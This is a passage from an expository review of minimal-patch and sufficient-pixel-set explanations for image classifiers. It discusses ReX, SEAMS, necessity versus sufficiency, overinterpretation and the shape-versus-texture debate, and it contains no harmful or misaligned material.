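Here $g(x)$ is the original confidence in the class, $g(\tilde{x})$ is the confidence for the partly replaced image, and $\alpha$ limits how much of the original stays visible. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly keeping more of the image is penalized. The program averages the first term over small random changes to the image, so the mask can't depend on one exact alignment. SEAMS is designed to preserve the confidence itself, so a mask that lowered it from 0.60 to 0.04 would receive a large penalty. Unlike ReX, it needs the network's gradients as well as its outputs.

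The researchers ran SEAMS five times on each of two networks, a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt, with different random seeds, and measured the overlap between masks with the Jaccard index. Masks from the same network had an average index of about 0.6, which means that two masks of equal size would share about three quarters of their area. Masks from different networks had an average index of 0.13, which corresponds to sharing less than a quarter.

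This is better evidence than the Dice coefficients for the claim that networks rely on different pixels, because it shows how little of the disagreement comes from chance in the search. It covers only two networks, but it is consistent with what Carter and colleagues found for handwritten digits.

Results from SEAMS also suggest that vision transformers may need fewer pixels than ReX finds. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that SEAMS ranked highest and filled in the rest from their surroundings, a ViT's confidence in the class averaged 74%, compared with 56% for the best older method. ReX needed 16.9% of the image just to keep the class ranked first for a similar ViT, but it filled the hidden area with zeros, which may make classification harder.

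### Overfitting or robustness

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake find it worrying that the largest networks need so little of a photograph. They call these networks "myopic" and suggest that very small sets may indicate *overfitting*, which means learning peculiarities of the training pictures that don't hold more widely. They also give a less worrying explanation. To get a small set, a network has to classify an image that is about 95% blank, unlike ordinary photographs, so networks that cope better with such images will have smaller sets.

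The networks with the smallest sets were among the most accurate on the validation photographs, so the accuracy figures don't support overfitting in its usual sense, which would make a network do worse on new pictures. These networks could still rely on quirks that all ImageNet photographs share. Checking this would require testing the networks on photographs from other sources to see whether those with small sets lose more accuracy.

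The training of these networks is a reason to favor robustness as the explanation. EVA and ConvNeXt V2, the two families with the smallest sets, were trained partly by predicting the hidden parts of masked pictures, so they had processed many partly blank images before anyone ran ReX on them. The older Inception networks, which had the largest sets, had no such training. But the families also differ in size and amount of training data, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A cleaner test would compare two copies of one network, one trained with masked pictures and one without.

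Needing only a small part of an image isn't necessarily a fault. People can recognize an object from a patch with about a tenth of the original image samples, and nobody concludes from this that they have learned the wrong things. It matters more whether the pixels in the set are related to the object.

### From pixels to named parts

A set of pixels from one photograph doesn't show how a network recognizes bee-eaters in general. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, try to derive general rules from single photographs by translating pixels into named parts.

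They divide each photograph into small regions of similar color and search for minimal combinations of regions that keep 90% of the classifier's confidence, as Shitole and colleagues did. To name the regions, they find a similar photograph whose parts people have already labeled, and copy each label to the region that matches best. A combination might then become a rule such as "head, wing and beak". Finally, the program looks for a short list of rules that covers as many photographs of the class as possible, adding at each step the rule that covers the most photographs not yet covered.

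The rules can also include positions, such as "head above body". One such relation can cover more photographs than any single list of parts, because it applies to several lists, such as "head and body" and "head, body and tail".

These rules are much easier to read than scattered pixels, but the translation loses information. The copied labels were right for only about 84% of regions. A rule also names a part without specifying which features of it the network uses. "Head and wing" would fit almost any bird, and Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for several classes. Throat color might distinguish a bee-eater from a kite, but the rule wouldn't mention it.

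They also removed relations involving the background, because they didn't find them meaningful. That makes the rules tidier, but whether a network relies on the background is one of the main things someone checking it would want to know.

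## What a minimal patch shows about how a model decides, and what it does not

Suppose a search finds that a network still labels a photograph "fox" when only one ear is visible. It would be natural to conclude that the network recognizes foxes by their pointed ears. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The ear alone is enough for the network to output "fox".
2. The ear is the minimal patch, and no other part of the photograph would have done as well.
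3. The ear does the same work in the whole photograph as it does alone.
4. The network uses the feature that a person notices in the patch, in this case the pointed shape.

The search directly tests only the first of these.

### Whether the patch is enough by itself

A network takes a full array of numbers as input, so the search can't test an ear alone. It fills the rest of the image with a masking value, and the result applies to the ear and the masking value together.

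An invented example shows how the filling can matter. Suppose a network's score for "fox" minus its score for "wolf" is

$$2 - 3b$$

where the 2 comes from the ear and $b$ is the brightness of the hidden area, from 0 for black to 1 for white. With a black mask, "fox" leads by 2. With a mid-grey mask it leads by 0.5, and with a white mask "wolf" leads by 1. The ear is sufficient with two of the three masks, so "the ear is enough" is true only if one adds which mask was behind it.

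Masked images also look unlike the photographs that most networks learn from. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake accept that this is true of virtually every image ReX creates, and suggest that networks may differ in which kinds of masking they can handle. If so, a network could have much larger minimal sets with a grey mask than with a blurred one.

A blurred copy of the photograph is a less unusual filling for the area outside the patch. Shitole and colleagues tried both zeros and heavy blur, and rounded the corners of their patches, because a plain mask adds sharp boundaries that the network may treat as features. But blur preserves the coarse layout and colors, so a patch showing only an ear could still be surrounded by a blurred orange shape on green, which gives the network much more information than the ear alone.

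Another problem is that a set can keep its label with very low confidence, as the washbasin set described earlier did at 0.04. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake leave open whether a set should no longer count below some level of confidence.

Chockler and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. They point out that a partly hidden picture is still a valid picture, since real objects often block one another. I expect this reply to be strongest when the mask covers a small area, but minimal sets usually leave about 95% of the image blank.

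Kelly, Chanchal and Blake reply that the sets almost always lie inside the outline a person has drawn around the object, or at least overlap it. If masking made a network's answers arbitrary, the sets should appear anywhere in the photograph. This is reasonable evidence, but a set can easily overlap the object by chance, especially when the object fills much of the photograph.

The most direct way to test whether the filling produces the label is to try several masking methods. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which a set of pixels has to keep the class under every masking method on a list. The list can include pasting the set onto a different photograph. If an ear keeps the label "fox" on grey, on blur and on a picture of a kitchen, the filling probably doesn't produce the label. In their own experiments, though, they filled the masked pixels only with zeros.

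The first premise therefore holds up fairly well, as long as the result comes with its mask and its confidence.

### Many patches that would do

Searches for minimal sets are approximate, so the set they return may contain unnecessary pixels. This is a small problem for someone who wants to know whether the network used the ear. A bigger problem is that other parts of the photograph might also have been enough to produce the same label.

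Chockler and colleagues found several minimal sets in a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labeled "racket". Two of them included part of the racket and had confidences of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and had a slightly higher confidence, 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would think the network was working properly, but the shorts alone might suggest that it had learned nothing about rackets.

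Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. If a classifier needed any five of ten regions, for example, there would be 252 minimal sets, and each region would appear in half of them.

Real counts are much lower, but they depend on how thorough the search is. When Shitole and colleagues combined only the ten most promising patches of each photograph, they found an average of 1.6 combinations with no patch in common. Their widest beam search found 1.9. If two combinations could share one patch, the averages rose to 3.2 and 4.5. These averages are higher than expected from the paper's breakdown. A wider search or a finer grid might find more combinations.

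ReX returns the set of pixels with the highest responsibility, but high responsibility doesn't show that this set is the most important one. A pixel has high responsibility when it belongs to small sufficient combinations of pixels, which doesn't mean that it decided the answer. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake describe the set as the place where the network concentrates most, though they don't claim that it is the only relevant information.

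The choice of search can change where the sets are. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran two searches on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a slow one that tried masking each remaining pixel in turn and a fast one that used the network's gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least. For the same network, the fast search returned sets concentrated along the edges of the picture, while the slow search did not. For another network, the slow search returned sets concentrated along the bottom edge, but this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers broke ties between pixels at random.

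All of these sets were sufficient, as Carter and colleagues stress, but their locations depend partly on how the search works.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found that minimal sets were slightly larger when a network was wrong, while Carter and colleagues found that they were larger when it was right, at every confidence threshold they tried. The two studies used different networks, pictures and rules for what counts as sufficient, so both results may be correct, but neither gives a general rule for spotting mistakes.

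The second premise is therefore usually false as stated. A search finds one patch that is enough for the model to recognize the object, but showing that no other patch is enough would take many more searches.

### What the patch does in the whole image

Even if the ear alone is enough for the network to recognize the fox, the network might not need it when the rest of the fox is visible. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, but removing that patch from the full image didn't reduce the network's confidence.

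The ear is then sufficient but not *necessary*. A set of pixels $S$ is necessary if masking it, and leaving everything else visible, changes the class. In the earlier notation, where $N$ is the classifier and $x$ the image,

$$N(x_{\bar S}) \ne N(x)$$

where $\bar S$ is every pixel outside $S$.

The invented photograph of a horse from the explanation of ReX shows the difference. It had four rectangles, and the classifier needed either the head and back or the head, legs and grass:

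| Hidden | Still visible | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Back, legs, grass | Not horse |
| Back | Head, legs, grass | Horse |
| Back and legs | Head, grass | Not horse |
| Head and back | Legs, grass | Not horse |

The head is necessary for the model's classification but not sufficient. ReX includes the back in the set it returns, but hiding the back doesn't change the classification, because the legs and grass can substitute for it. A user who saw the head and back highlighted couldn't tell that only the head was necessary.

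Kelly and Chockler propose looking for a *complete explanation*, which is a set that is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both. The head and back together qualify. So do the head, legs and grass, because hiding them leaves only the back. An image can therefore have more than one complete explanation, but hiding any one of them changes the network's label.

To search for a complete explanation, the program adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility and masks the same pixels in the original. It stops when the model assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns that class to the second.

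In the washbasin photograph, the complete explanation had a confidence of 0.76, higher than the 0.60 for the whole photograph. When the program masked the explanation, the network's answer changed to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence down to exactly 0.60, the program had to add pixels until it had restored 82% of the photograph. The added pixels lowered the confidence even though the network labeled them "washbasin" when it received them alone.

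The label a model gives after masking suggests what the hidden pixels had ruled out. When the program hid an area that included the muzzle in a photograph of a colobus monkey, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. Apparently the model could recognize a monkey from the rest of the photograph but needed the hidden area to tell which kind. Masking part of a photograph of a ladybug similarly changed the label to "leaf beetle".

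This test has the same weakness as the sufficiency test, because a partly masked photograph is also an unusual image. For example, MobileNet, a small network, misclassified one photograph as "ox", and masking the complete explanation changed the label to "moped" with a confidence of 0.13. That result is weak evidence about how the model decides.

### When more pixels change the answer

The effect of a set of pixels can also depend on which other pixels are present. In the ladybug photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough to make ResNet50 output "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) For the whole photograph, which includes all of these pixels, the label is "ladybug" again.

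So the sufficient set alone can't account for the label the model gives the whole photograph. Something else in the photograph has to cancel the effect of the pixels that led to "eft".

The example violates the assumption of monotonicity, that adding pixels to a sufficient set never changes the class. Sufficient and necessary sets are therefore not guaranteed to overlap, as they would be under monotonicity. To see why monotonicity guarantees an overlap, suppose a sufficient set and a necessary set had no pixels in common. Hiding the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible, along with other pixels, so the class would stay the same, which contradicts the definition of a necessary set as one whose removal changes the class.

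The proof fails without monotonicity, as the ladybug example shows. Hiding everything except the sufficient set and the few added pixels produces the label "eft". The hidden area therefore contains a necessary set, meaning pixels that can't all be hidden without changing the answer. This set shares no pixels with the sufficient set and can be in an entirely different part of the photograph.

The most serious problem for the third premise is that a patch can pass the sufficiency test and still give no information about which pixels the network needed when it classified the original image.

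### What this means for the original search

The search for MIRCs also relies on monotonicity because it ends a branch at the first patch that isn't recognized, so it can miss recognizable patches when applied to a network. A wrong stop at the first step cuts off 3,125 of the 15,625 six-step routes, although patches on other branches will cover some of the same parts of the image.

The patches that the search returns are still MIRCs, because the definition depends only on the patch and its five descendants, and the search tests all six. But if the search misses some patches, we cannot tell from the results how many minimal patches a photograph has, how small they get, or whether a certain part of the object never appears in one.

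The original search has one advantage over methods that build a set up from a blank image. It starts with the whole photograph and reaches a MIRC only through a series of smaller patches that were all recognized, so there is at least one way to restore the surroundings step by step while the object stays recognizable. A sufficient set from ReX comes with no such series, which is why adding a few pixels could change the label from ladybug to newt.

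A chain of recognized patches shows only that the object can still be recognized at each step. The viewer or network may have relied on different features each time. A viewer or network that sees the whole horse, for example, has little reason to depend on the one curve that matters in the final patch.

### Patches that make no sense to people

The fourth premise is that when people see an ear or a beak in a minimal patch, the network also responded to it as an ear or a beak. Carter and colleagues studied patches in which people can't recognize any such feature.

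"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" uses the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation may not lower accuracy on new pictures, because the pattern in those pixels can be real and appear in the test pictures too. The paper's opening example is a skin cancer classifier that had learned to rely on rulers, which doctors tend to place next to a mark they already find suspicious.

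In an experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network and set the others to zero, which left about 51 pixels, often scattered. A ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the full images correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced images.

Four people then tried to classify 100 pictures reduced in this way, choosing from the ten classes:

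| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| All (from an earlier test by someone else) | About 94% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so people got very little information from the smallest subsets. That information may have come from color, such as blue for sky or sea.

The gap between the network's 95% accuracy and people's 19% is less dramatic than it looks, because the search chose pixels that would preserve this particular network's answers. Its accuracy could hardly fall. Other networks provide a fairer comparison. When Carter and colleagues tested a second ResNet18 on the same reduced pictures, differing from the first only in its random starting point, it got 25.8% right. A ResNet20 got 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. These results are much closer to people's accuracy than to the original network's, although people didn't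 see the same pictures.

So most of what made these pixels sufficient was specific to one trained network. This supports the main point about interpretation, perhaps more strongly than the human test does. If another network with the same design and training data can't use the pixels, a person is unlikely to see in them what the first network responded to.

Carter and colleagues also argue that the pixels contain real patterns from the data and aren't just a quirk of the network, because new networks trained only on the reduced pictures reached about 95% accuracy on other reduced pictures. I don't think this settles the question. A trained network's answer determined which pixels to keep, so their arrangement may itself reveal the class. If the search tended to keep the left edge for ships and the top for airplanes, a new network could tell the two apart by the position of the pixels, even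 if those pixels contained no information about ships.

Randomly chosen pixels can't leak the answer like this, yet they are surprisingly informative. ResNet18 networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 51% accuracy. On ImageNet, Inception v3 networks trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for pixels that the search had chosen and 77.2% for an ordinary network on full photographs. Much of the information in these scattered pixels may be the coarse layout of the picture, which is a meaningful feature.

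### Plates, bamboo and sky

Many of the ImageNet patches lie outside the object. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels for Inception v3 were mainly on the plate's outline and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. On average, about 9% of the image was enough for a confidence of 0.9, and the pixels clustered near the borders of the photographs.

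The border pattern conflicts with the reply that minimal sets mostly fall on the object. This may be partly because Carter and colleagues used different networks and required higher confidence. But they also used the fast search here, which had favored the edges of the small pictures. It won't be clear how much of the border pattern comes from the network rather than the search until someone runs both searches on the same ImageNet photographs.

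Carter and colleagues show that the background can be enough for the network to classify an image. They conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, which is a slightly stronger claim. Showing that would require hiding the table and checking whether the network still outputs "pizza". It may well do so, but the result would still be a concern, because a network that outputs "traffic light" for a piece of sky could do the same when there is no traffic light.

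Two changes made the pixel sets larger. One was averaging the outputs of several networks, which makes sense if each network depends on different pixels. The other was setting a random fifth of the pixels to zero during training and testing. The second change lowered a ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it on distorted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

One suggested explanation for the small minimal sets of large modern networks is that training on partly hidden pictures makes a network better at classifying them, so it needs fewer pixels. The second result makes this look less certain, because training with missing pixels led to larger sets. The cases aren't quite alike, though, since scattered missing pixels are different from large hidden areas.

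### Shape or texture

Even a patch that lies on the object contains several features. A fox's ear, for example, has a pointed outline, a texture of short fur and a reddish color. The patch can't show which of these the network used, and researchers have found this hard to establish even with tests designed for the purpose.

For several years, the standard view was that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture. This view came from an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. Networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

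Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how this experiment was set up. The "texture" also included color and pieces of outline, and there was more of it because it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have nudged them toward shape. More generally, a network may prefer one feature when two conflict but not depend on that feature in ordinary pictures.

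So Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They used a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges to reduce texture, and greyscale to remove color. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs:

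| Observer | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (trained on captioned pictures) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small shapes in the images were broken up than when textures were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

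The columns aren't directly comparable because the changes weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Losing most of a feature will lower accuracy more than losing half of one. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce a feature, and that shuffling adds new edges.

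Comparing observers within a column is safer. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network seems to depend on texture much more than people do, though texture may not be its main cue. Training also matters a lot. Two networks with the same design but different training kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy after the same shuffling, so a finding about what one ResNet-50 uses may not hold for another.

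Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often couldn't agree on what texture the mixed pictures showed. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the class of the shape 4% of the time and the class of the texture 21% of the time on average. Most of their answers matched neither, so their well-known preference for texture is based on a minority of answers.

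Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%. They think the measure Burgert and colleagues used has a similar fault and doesn't fully account for fine texture.

Their alternative uses separate pictures for each feature, such as the shape of a clock or the texture of a honeycomb. If the right class is in place $r_i$ in a network's ranking for picture $i$, the network's sensitivity to that feature is

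$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A first place counts as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a hundredth place as 1/100. The preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. A ResNet-50 scored 0.49, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older mixed pictures.

The 0.49 also warrants some caution. Kim and colleagues picked classes that people and networks could recognize from shape alone or texture alone, and they aimed for a balance between the two, so a result near one half is partly what we would expect from the selection. As with pixels, the features that are sufficient for recognition are not necessarily the ones a network uses. A network that can recognize a honeycomb from its texture may not use texture when the outline is also visible.

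The dispute isn't over, but it has weakened the simple claim that these networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Researchers still disagree about texture after testing it on thousands of pictures, so looking at a striped patch from one photograph of a zebra can't show that the network used the stripes.

### Where, which and how

The word "explanation" tends to cover three questions that are better kept separate: where in the image the evidence lies, which feature in that area carries it, and what computation turns that feature into an answer.

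A minimal patch identifies one area of an image that is enough for a network to recognize the object when a given mask covers the rest. A necessity test can also show whether the network needs that area when the rest of the image is visible.

To find out which feature matters, researchers can change the patch while keeping its size and position. With the fox's ear, they could smooth the fur but keep the outline, round off the tip but keep the fur, or shift the color. If the network loses the label only when the tip is rounded, the pointed shape probably matters. Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested people this way by recoloring a few pixels so that a horse's eye was no longer dark. The same experiment can be done on a network. The changes should be about equally large, for the reason that made the table above hard to read, and they should be repeated in the whole photograph, where the network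 can use other features.

Even when we know which feature a model uses, we may not know how it computes its answer from that feature. Funke and colleagues give an example. Each picture contained a main outline made of straight lines and some shorter distracting lines, and the task was to determine whether the outline was closed. People are thought to solve this by following the line around. A ResNet-50 got 99.95% right, but that accuracy alone doesn't show that it used the same method.

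The researchers then trained BagNet-33, which can't combine the positions of details more than 33 pixels apart and so can't follow a long outline. It still reached close to 90% accuracy, so small patches were enough for most of the task. The model relied on a shortcut. A loose end on a short line usually meant that the outline was open, because the distracting lines were all too long to produce that pattern within one small window.

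Funke and colleagues tested whether the ResNet-50 used the same shortcut as BagNet-33 by making some of the distracting lines short too. BagNet-33 then failed, but the ResNet-50 still did well, so it probably didn't depend much on the loose ends. It hadn't learned what a closed outline is either, because its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines had a different color or thickness. How it did the task remained unknown. The human results also leave the method open, since the drop in recognition from MIRC to sub-MIRC fits both checking a guess and accumulating evidence.

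Tests on pictures can rule out methods a network might use to recognize objects, but to find the one it does use, researchers also have to intervene inside it. Funke and colleagues note that *ablation*, removing part of a system to see what stops working, can be done far more precisely in a network than in a brain. Minimal patches would be well suited to such interventions. Researchers could run a network on a MIRC and on its sub-MIRC, then copy the activity of a few units from the first run into the second. If the correct label came back, those units would carry the information the crop had removed. Switching the same units off while the network processed the whole photograph would show whether the correct label depended on them there too.

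In these experiments, restoring a unit's activity tests whether it is sufficient, and switching it off tests whether it is necessary, so one result doesn't imply the other. Other units may take over when one is silent, just as the legs and grass substituted for the horse's back. Altering activity may also put the network in a state that no real picture would produce, so the masking problem can arise in deeper layers too.
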